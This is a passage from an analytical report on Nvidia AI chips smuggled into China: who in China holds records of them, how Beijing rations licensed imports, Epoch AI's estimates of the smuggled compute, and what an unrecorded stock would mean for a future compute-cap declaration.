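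A procurement notice shows what a unit asked for, which may differ from what it received. The records run from 2019 to 2025, so some requests could predate the first export controls in October 2022. Some notices gave only technical specifications, and the researchers inferred the chip from those. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, pointed out that the numbers were tiny compared with the hundred thousand or more chips in a typical advanced AI system. The small numbers are a fair answer to the claim that these purchases changed the military balance, but they don't show whether officials knew about the purchases.

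University records can be stronger evidence, because some document a completed purchase. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which works closely with the military and has been on a US export blacklist for 25 years, bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to The Yeshiva World's *BLACKLIST BREACHED*. וואלה's *בצל פרשת הריגול* (2026) reports that the university used local suppliers. By then US rules allowed licensed sales of the H200 to China, so the chips could have been smuggled or passed on by a licensed buyer, and the university may not know which.

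C4ADS (2026) found purchases of 56 restricted chips in Chinese government records, for a total of $1.7 million. The buyers contracted with companies that lacked credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and warns that its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Its shipment data come from the countries the goods passed through, so they can show that a chip left Malaysia for Hong Kong, but not what any Chinese official recorded when it arrived.

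In August 2024, C4ADS and The New York Times identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips, showing that people outside intelligence agencies could uncover these purchases. Chinese officials who read the foreign press have therefore known for more than two years that their institutions' purchasing records contained many clues, and the purchases continued.

### Who holds which part of the record

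Each of these bodies probably has some of the information needed for a ledger. The table lists what each is likely to hold, inferred partly from the kind of work it does.

| Body | What it probably holds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | Files on shipments it helped with | Chips that private brokers moved without it |
| Central bank registry | Serial numbers, borrowers and lenders | Many chip models, and all equipment outside loans and leases |
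| State-owned lenders | Descriptions and values of servers they financed | Servers that others financed or that the owner bought outright |
| State telecom operators | Live data on their own chips, and names of hosted customers | What is inside customers' machines |
| Universities and military units | Contracts, prices and often models | The route the chips took, and private purchases |
| Customs | Importer, date, value and product code | Some chip models, misdeclared goods and later movements |

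Combining these records would be harder than collecting them, because they don't identify chips in the same way. The registry uses a server's serial number, a procurement notice may give only a model name, and a customs entry may describe a pallet of computers. If a university leases a server from a state-owned lender, the same eight chips could appear in all three records, and an official who added them up would count 24.

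The press investigations may have counted some of the same machines. The New York Times found nearly 400 servers, Reuters up to 764 servers and modules, and Bloomberg one rack and 33 servers, all in financing records for a loosely connected group of companies. If the three sets don't overlap, they total about 1,200 machines. If the largest set contains the other two, the total is no more than 764. Someone with all the filings could check for overlap by comparing serial numbers, but this isn't possible with procurement notices that don't list them.

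Records also go out of date. A loan filing shows that a server was collateral on a certain day. By the time the borrower repays the loan, the server may have been sold or moved to another province, and the lender no longer has a reason to ask. A ledger has to track a chip for as long as the chip works, but an agency that knows about it from one transaction will usually stop watching when the transaction ends.

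A customs bureau has no obvious power to demand files from the spy service, which would have good reason to refuse because the files would identify its brokers and cover companies. A Communist Party body might be able to order the agencies to share. Xi Jinping created the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, and Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's top leadership committee, runs it. According to Anadolu Ajansı, the commission coordinates the effort to overcome foreign technology controls and ranks above the ministries, and its budget and plans are not public. It is a likely candidate if any office in Beijing has tried to assemble a full picture, but there is no public sign that it has.

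### What secret knowledge does to a claim of good faith

China might one day accept a compute cap and leave most of the smuggled chips out of its baseline declaration. If nobody in the government knew about them, this would be an honest mistake, and the natural remedy would be more time and a better survey. But if the Ministry of State Security had files on some of them, China would be concealing those chips, even if the diplomat who signed the declaration had never seen the files. The other parties would care little which office had withheld the information, because their agreement would be with the Chinese state.

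The size of the secret record matters. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ministry has files on 5% of the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's central estimate. If a declaration omitted all 660,000, most of the omission would come from ignorance. But someone would have knowingly held back 33,000 H100e, more than the 25,000 H100s that could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months. Those chips would matter much less if they were spread over dozens of sites, but only the ministry would know whether they were.

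The loan filings are a more immediate problem because outsiders have seen them. If China left the GB300 rack in Shanghai out of a future declaration, American negotiators could produce a filing from November 2026. The Chinese delegation might truthfully reply that none of its members had checked the filings, but that would be a weak answer because foreign reporters had.

Secrecy alone would not prove bad faith, since governments routinely keep intelligence files from their own diplomats. The ministry could contribute to an honest declaration without opening its files, by reporting how many chips it knows of and where they are but not how they got there. If the people who draw up the declaration are allowed to ask the ministry for this information, they could finish the count faster. Otherwise, China could submit a number that its negotiators believe but another part of its government knows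 to be false.

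## The case that Beijing now wants fewer foreign chips

Since September 2025 Chinese officials have pressed companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips, including models that Washington lets Nvidia sell them. Beijing may have tolerated the gray market while Chinese chipmakers had nothing comparable to offer, and may be ending that tolerance because it now wants companies to buy Chinese chips. The evidence that Beijing rations legal imports is good, but the evidence that it is also trying to keep out smuggled chips is much weaker. Import permits create records only of the chips they cover, so they don't show the state how many chips have been smuggled in.

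### From a regulator's order to port inspections

In mid-September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, ordered large technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia. The order was not public, and accounts of its scope differ. Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reports that the regulator told Alibaba and others to stop testing one chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders for it. Several companies had indicated they would buy tens of thousands. According to the Financial Times, the order covered all Nvidia products.

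The RTX Pro 6000D is a workstation chip that buyers can also use for AI. Nvidia designed it, like the H20, to comply with US export controls. The Financial Times reported that senior officials in Beijing had decided Chinese chips now performed about as well as these two, and that China aimed to triple its output of advanced chips in 2026. Shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, rose 7.1% the day the news broke, according to Fortune (2025). Investors may also have been reacting to a report that day that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made lithography machine, a type of chipmaking equipment that China has had to import.

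Customs officers then enforced the order at the ports. Three people told the Financial Times that the inspections were first meant to make sure companies stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Only one said customs had since widened the checks to all advanced semiconductors, partly to catch smuggled ones. Two said some officials were also checking companies' past imports for false declarations. As part of the same controls, Chinese authorities investigated Tower Research, an American trading firm, for allegedly smuggling hardware that included advanced chips.

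The best-sourced part of the crackdown therefore concerned two models that buyers had little reason to smuggle, and a campaign against smuggling would hardly have started with them. The inspections could still have caught smuggled chips, since an officer searching for H20s might well open a crate containing a banned B200.

The review of old declarations could help a later count more than the inspections could, because it might show which shipments of "servers" contained accelerators. Customs does not appear to have published any results. The Tower case is weak evidence of how Beijing treats its own companies, because Tower is a foreign trading firm, not a Chinese AI developer or a Shenzhen dealer.

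### Why Beijing would refuse chips that companies want

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold them none. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) attributes this mainly to Beijing's distrust of Washington. The US had barred the H20 in 2025 and agreed three months later to allow it again, so Chinese officials had little reason to let the country's AI industry depend on the H200.

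The commentary compares the policy with China's treatment of foreign payment cards. In the early 2000s Beijing kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments, and merchants put up with worse service from the Chinese company UnionPay while it improved. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process its first domestic transaction there until 2024. Similarly, Beijing might accept weaker AI models for some years in return for a strong chip industry. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by Brookings, warns that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and would give Chinese cloud companies less reason to adapt their software to local hardware.

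Brookings also argues that China can manage without American chips. DeepSeek optimized its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chip, and Beijing may care more about spreading capable AI through the economy than about having the best model. This argument is less convincing. Brookings calls the reported evasion of US controls marginal in scale, but Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power. If that estimate is even roughly right, Chinese companies were still relying heavily on American hardware while their government promoted Chinese alternatives. The comparison with payment cards also fails here. Beijing could keep Visa out just by withholding a license, because merchants could not buy access to its network from a dealer, as companies can with smuggled chips.

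### Rationing the H200

In the summer of 2026 Beijing moved from refusing the H200 to rationing it. In July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which recounts this report, notes that the H200 is useful for training and that Chinese alternatives cannot yet match it in some respects. The policy would give Chinese chipmakers the inference work and admit foreign chips for the work that Chinese chips do less well.

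Few chips had arrived by then. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). US licenses allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

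By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (via AsiaOne). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but Beijing had not approved imports in large volumes. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the stockpile holds nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. The lack of approval is the strongest evidence that Beijing wants to limit its dependence on American chips, because a government that only wanted as much computing power as possible would have let the stockpile in.

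Nvidia's sales seem too small to account for the stockpile, though. Kessler's testimony suggests that the company had shipped very few chips before mid-July. Its licensed sales in the quarter to late October were $2.4 billion, which would be only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, about a fifteenth of what Northwestern Polytechnical University paid per H200 that October. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the sales, or the two people may have overestimated the stockpile.

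### The RTX PRO 5500

Beijing has been more welcoming to a weaker chip. In September 2026, Nvidia released the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation graphics card that complies with US export rules. That month the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies how many they planned to buy, and told some that it intended to approve the purchases. *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) attributes this to The Information and adds that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

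By October 20, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million cards at about $11,400 each, and Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million in total, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). By early December the total had passed 10 million. *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026) reports that companies had found in early tests that they could link the cards in bulk to pretrain small AI models, though this used more electricity than data-center chips would.

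These orders suggest that Beijing doesn't simply want fewer foreign chips. A year after telling companies to cancel their orders for one export-compliant workstation chip, it was preparing to approve another. Chinese chipmakers' limited output may explain the change. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that the company was restricting sales abroad because it could barely meet demand for AI chips at home. If limited output is the reason, Beijing could turn against foreign chips again when Chinese production grows.

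The purchase plans would give the ministry a very inaccurate list of companies and quantities. Nvidia told partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested, one of Reuters' sources said. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* puts the share at 1%. On orders of 6 million cards, deliveries could therefore range from 60,000 to 600,000. Companies that expect to receive a tenth of an order also have good reason to ask for ten times what they need. Officials would need delivery records to count the cards.

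### What approval records, and what scarcity hides

Chinese officials who decide on H200 imports case by case need to know at least which company wants the chips and how many. If they approve the chips only for training, they presumably also ask about the intended use. Washington's license conditions create a second set of records on the same chips. Approved H200s are therefore probably the best-documented foreign accelerators in China, at least when they arrive. But a permit won't show where a chip is two years later unless the holder has to report when it moves.

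Companies also have little reason to hide a legal purchase. Weimob, a Chinese provider of commerce and marketing services, plans to buy about 5,000 RTX PRO 5500s for its own computing cluster and lease out spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). Because the plan is public, anyone trying to count Chinese hardware knows to ask Weimob about these chips.

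Beijing has approved a handful of large companies to buy H200s, and the supply of RTX PRO 5500s falls far short of orders. A smaller developer or regional data center without approval that wants chips for training may have to choose between waiting a long time for Chinese hardware and buying from a dealer. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had already traveled from Hong Kong to the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many.

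If a US-approved buyer receives an H200 by an indirect route without Beijing's permission, the import may comply with US law but break Chinese law, the reverse of the usual legal position. Public reports do not make clear whether the case-by-case permission is a formal import restriction or informal guidance. If it is a formal restriction, the import would break Chinese law, and the holder would have a reason to hide the chip from Beijing that a holder in early 2025 usually did not have.

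Many Chinese technology companies also avoid owning Nvidia hardware directly because it could expose them to US sanctions, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, an April 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. They can rent from another company instead, so an official who asked the large internet companies what chips they owned could get accurate answers and still miss many of the chips they were using.

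Prices suggest that chips have become hard for these buyers to find. One person told Reuters that by the end of October 2026, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that even A100 servers, whose chips were five years old, had tripled in price by June.

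| When | Server | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Eight B200s | 3 to 3.5 million yuan | Wu and Olcott |
| April 2026 | B300 | About 7 million yuan | The Standard |
| June 2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan | James |
| June 2026 | A100 | Up to $82,000 | James |
| End of October 2026 | Eight H200s | Over 6 million yuan | AsiaOne |
| End of October 2026 | Blackwell, model not given | Over 20 million yuan | AsiaOne |

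The October figures are asking prices from a single person. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) points out that the H200 quote does not confirm a sale. The quote is for a whole server and works out to 750,000 yuan or more per chip, while Northwestern Polytechnical paid 437,350 yuan per card the same month. The server's other components account for part of the gap, but the comparison suggests that some buyers were paying well below the quoted price.

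High prices also increase the reward for smuggling. At the reported prices, a dealer who could still buy an H200 server for roughly 2 million yuan, the October 2025 price, could ask 4 million yuan more for it a year later. Tighter enforcement would deter some dealers, but those who remained would have more to gain from each server and a stronger reason to avoid leaving records.

### Real enforcement or selective enforcement

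If Beijing is enforcing limits on all foreign chips, fewer smuggled chips will arrive, and customs will build up records of those it finds. Under selective enforcement, customs would instead stop the chips that compete most directly with Chinese products and let through the B200s and B300s that are most useful for training. Chinese chipmakers would gain customers, leading AI companies would still get the hardware they needed, and the state would learn little about that hardware.

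Evidence that could distinguish the two includes things such as a customs announcement of seized B300s, charges against a Chinese data center for buying chips that an importer had misdeclared, or published fines from the review of old declarations. There seems to be no public report of any of these.

Other governments have acted publicly. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 B300 servers allegedly sold to Chinese customers, and described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure," according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). US authorities arrested the owner of a California company accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million in servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*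 reports that Malaysian customs seized 30 servers containing $12 million worth of AI chips.

Shenzhen would be an obvious place for a Chinese seizure, because it borders Hong Kong and has an electronics market where banned chips were still on sale in November 2026. *深圳海关三年查获走私行为立案1.9万余起* (王, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on three years of the city's customs work, lists more than 1,800 criminal cases, more than 19,000 other smuggling cases and 2,177 kilograms of drugs, but does not mention AI chips. The report is short and names no seized goods except drugs, so the omission is weak evidence that customs seized no chips. Beijing could also have punished buyers without announcing it, since a published case would draw attention to China's need for American hardware.

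The timing of the price increases is some further evidence that port inspections alone did not cut off smuggled chips. Chinese port inspections were under way by October 2025, when an H200 server cost about 2 million yuan. B300 prices began to climb only in early 2026, and they rose sharply once the gray market came under pressure, according to The Standard. If the inspections had cut off supply, prices should have jumped sooner, though dealers may have had stock to sell first. James attributes the increases reported in June to a US crackdown on smuggling and a Chinese customs freeze on legally approved chips. If that is right, Beijing made Nvidia chips scarcer mainly by holding back legal ones, and the pressure on smugglers came largely from Washington.

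The Hong Kong stockpile is evidence against the simplest version of selective enforcement, in which Beijing spares training chips. The H200 is well suited to training, yet 600,000 of them are in storage. But Beijing might have reason to treat legal and smuggled chips differently. Large numbers of cheap H200s could take orders away from Huawei, whereas a smuggled server at three times last year's price is much less of a threat. The high price would work rather like an import tariff, leaving Nvidia hardware to the buyers who need it most and pushing other buyers toward Chinese chips. No official is known to have described the policy this way, but this reasoning would explain why Beijing has been strict with licensed chips and has taken little visible action against dealers.

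Purchases in 2027 may not settle the question either. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The article's sources blame the new US rules, especially the limits on renting chips abroad, rather than orders from Beijing. They also doubt that Chinese manufacturers can supply enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Chinese companies could therefore buy far fewer American chips in 2027 even if Beijing did nothing more to stop them, and some of those left short would still have reason to buy smuggled chips.

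## How much computing power a Chinese count would miss

A Chinese count that left out every smuggled chip would probably have missed about a third of the country's computing power at the end of 2025. The share depends on how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by then. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

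### Counting chips as they leave the supply chain

Nobody can observe the total directly, so Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a broker, so good counts at those two points should roughly agree.

The first estimate covers diversion, when chips leave legitimate channels. Epoch AI listed cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone to China or gone missing, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 282,000 H100e. Cases involving two companies, Supermicro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), account for nearly 90% of the total.

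Epoch AI then adjusted the list for three things:

- **Chips that never reached China.** It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.
- **False or exaggerated reports.** It assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate.
- **Undetected smuggling.** Its median assumption is that about 25% of smuggling comes to light.

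A simplified version takes the middle of each range. That leaves 106,000 H100e for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for all the other cases:

*(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e*

Epoch AI itself used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. The median was about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

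The detection rate affects the estimate most. In the simplified version, a rate of 10% gives about 1.5 million H100e and 80% gives about 190,000. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where it puts detection at 25% and 33% respectively. It also argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover the earlier deals. These are reasonable grounds for a guess, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI's report gives two upper ends for its range, 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.

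The calculation also assumes three undiscovered chips for each discovered one, whatever the size of the case. This is questionable because a scheme worth billions of dollars is probably easier to find than a dealer with a few dozen chips. If investigators and reporters found 80% of smuggling on the scale of Supermicro and Megaspeed but only 10% of the rest, the simplified version would give about 400,000 H100e.

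### Counting chips as dealers sell them

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, a method Epoch AI took from Grunewald and Fist. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips in 2024. Typical values within those ranges, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then raises this to about 146,000 to include chips that buyers import without a broker.

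Reporters wrote less about the number of dealers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened that range to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers, such as Gate of the Era, from April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20. Over both years, the resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion results because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median, 660,000, is still closer to the resale figure. Both sets include a few very large totals, and averaging them raises the median.

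Averaging the two methods also narrowed the range, which is justified only if their errors are independent. The methods overlap somewhat, because several cases appear in both and both depend on what journalists happened to find. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger than the published range.

### Supermicro

The largest case on the list still consists mostly of allegations. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office, and an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

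Prosecutors give a firm figure for only part of the total, alleging that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the total arrived because another passage in the indictment alleges that the buyer could not have stored or used so many servers and that most went to China.

The defendants allegedly hid the fact that the machines were missing by filling a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a US government inspection, the broker and an associate used a hair dryer to loosen serial number stickers and put them on the replicas, according to the US Department of Justice. If that is true, a search by serial number could lead to a replica in Southeast Asia while the real server runs in China with another label or none.

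The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Reuters). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish that $2.5 billion in servers reached China. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

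In a smaller case, the allegation also went well beyond what investigators later established. The US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that Hao Global and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which would be several thousand chips. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 that a plea deal indicates reached China.

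### Megaspeed's missing chips

The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker because it rests on a gap between the number of processors the company imported and the number Nvidia counted at its sites. The 50,000 missing processors could be in China, at a site that Nvidia did not inspect, or with another buyer. The simplified diversion estimate of 610,000 H100e falls to about 435,000 if none of them reached China and rises to about 790,000 if all of them did.

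Investigators have not established whether Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, SpeedMatrix, re-exported any chips. On November 13, 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)). The next day, the home minister said police had been investigating the allegations since April 2025. He would not say whether they had found supporting evidence (Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026)).

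Washington put SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, on a trade blacklist before the outcome was known. The data center company DayOne then cut ties with SpeedMatrix, as Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported on December 3. The blacklisting is an administrative decision and does not prove where the chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted processors. The audit would provide a third count, but Megaspeed would be commissioning it while under suspicion itself.

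Gigabyte, which built the rack of 72 Blackwell chips that a Shanghai company pledged as collateral for a loan, said on November 30 that the rack had first gone to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026)). This confirms the route for one machine but does not connect it with Megaspeed.

### Cases that came to light after April 2026

One of two later prosecutions, in Taiwan, involves 130 B300 servers. Prosecutors in the city of Keelung say 74 of them reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). If each server held eight chips, and a B300 counts for about as much as a B200, the 74 servers amount to roughly 1,500 H100e.

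The other case involves Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in California, whom US authorities arrested in October for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports the allegation that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid EarthMade more than $176 million. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui sold to the Chinese government.

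Prosecutors have not said how many chips were involved. In one alleged order, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. Another case on Epoch AI's list works out to $25,000 per H100. At those prices, $300 million would buy 8,500 to 12,000 chips.

Most or all of the alleged shipments in the Lui case fall within the period that Epoch AI studied, but the case is missing from its April list, so some smuggling comes to light two years late. One case of this size adds only about 3% or 4% to the list, which is too little to show whether the detection rate is closer to 10% or 80%.

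| Case | Approximate size in H100e | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000, if all of it reached China | One guilty plea; the co-founder denies the charges |
| Megaspeed | 111,000, if all the missing chips reached China | Malaysian investigations continue |
| Lui | 8,500 to 12,000, if the chips were H100s | Indictment and arrest |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |
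| Keelung | 1,500 | Indictment |

Only the Hao Global figure rests on a plea deal that covers the quantity. It is about 0.3% of the 660,000.

### Other estimates and Nvidia's denials

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the think tank CNAS (2025), estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. Later estimates build on this one. As a rough check, they also used the online listings they had counted. Sellers who mentioned their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If those averages held for every listing, about 100,000 chips were on sale at once. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable, and several dealers may have been advertising the same chips.

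Aqib Zakaria extended the estimate to 2025 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis for a newsletter on China and technology. Epoch AI puts the three side by side:

| Period | Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
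| 2025 | Epoch AI | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk combined | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Both years | Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the more powerful Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS resale method. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates would be off in the same direction.

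Nvidia has long played down the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* quotes its claim that "there is no evidence of chip diversion," which the guilty pleas have since made untenable. In 2026, after American prosecutors charged three more people with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand, Nvidia claimed only that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us," according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. This could be true even if smuggling is common, because smugglers often buy finished servers from other manufacturers. The Keelung case is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's account of its safeguards, since prosecutors accuse one of its managers of authorizing the release of the chips.

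Whether smuggling is "a drop in the bucket," as Nvidia has also described it, depends on what it is compared with. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100e is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which a company that sells worldwide could fairly call small. For a Chinese count, the relevant comparison is with China's own stock.

### The missing share

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. If a count recorded all of those and none of the smuggled chips, the missing share would be:

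*missing share = smuggled chips ÷ (1.2 million + smuggled chips)*

| Smuggled chips (H100e) | Missing share if none are on record | Missing share if half are on record |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 10% |
| 660,000 | 35% | 18% |
| 1.6 million | 57% | 29% |

The shares understate the error in a declaration. At the median, a country that declared 1.2 million H100e would have 1.86 million, or 55% more. At the high estimate, it would have more than twice what it declared.

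The middle column is a worst case, because it treats every smuggled chip as unrecorded. Importers who declared their servers to Chinese customs and paid duty left a record, and trade statistics suggest that many did. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. If Epoch AI is right, smugglers deceived the Malaysian authorities about where the servers were going but declared them to Chinese customs.

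At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. If Chinese customs recorded those and missed all the others, the missing share at the median would fall from 35% to 26%. This estimate is rough because the two countries may value the same goods differently or disagree about the origin of goods in transit, and some of the servers may have contained no AI chips.

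### How new chips dilute the gap

The missing share would shrink as China added recorded chips. If smuggling stopped at the end of 2025 and the recorded stock doubled every year, the 660,000 unrecorded H100e would make up 22% of the total after one year and 12% after two. If smuggling instead continued at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year, the share would fall much more slowly.

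| End of | Recorded stock (H100e) | Missing share if smuggling stopped | Missing share if smuggling continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.2 million | 35% | 35% |
| 2026 | 2.4 million | 22% | 32% |
| 2027 | 4.8 million | 12% | 25% |

Smuggling continued, since dealers were still selling B300 servers in mid-2026. But it may have slowed, because investigators broke up several large operations and prices rose sharply. If the recorded stock doubled, the true figure for 2026 therefore probably lies between the two right-hand columns.

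The recorded stock of 1.2 million H100e may not double in a year. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would supply half of the increase needed, but Beijing has not let most of them in. Chinese factories cannot easily make up the difference, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the recorded stock grew by only 50% a year, the missing share would still be about 27% after one year and 20% after two, even with no further smuggling.

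Dilution also reduces only the share. The 660,000 H100e would still exist until the chips failed or their owners scrapped them, and for some purposes that number matters more than the share.

### What a tenth of the smuggled chips could train

Suppose that someone gathered 66,000 H100s, a tenth of the median estimate, in one well-connected cluster. If each chip sustained 40% of its peak of about 10^15 operations a second, then in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster would perform:

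*66,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10^26 operations*

These chips would be less than 4% of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Missing them would look like a minor error in a national total, but they could complete a training run twice as large as California's threshold for a frontier model. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, sets that threshold at 10^26 operations.

The developers of the best models of 2026 do not appear to have published how much computing power they used for training, so only a rough comparison based on hardware is possible. Epoch AI notes that 660,000 H100e is about what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. With all of it, xAI could have done 2 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, ten times as many as the hypothetical cluster. In practice, developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so their largest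 runs would be smaller. The hidden run would probably still be smaller than the largest American ones, but it would be big enough to matter under a cap on training runs.

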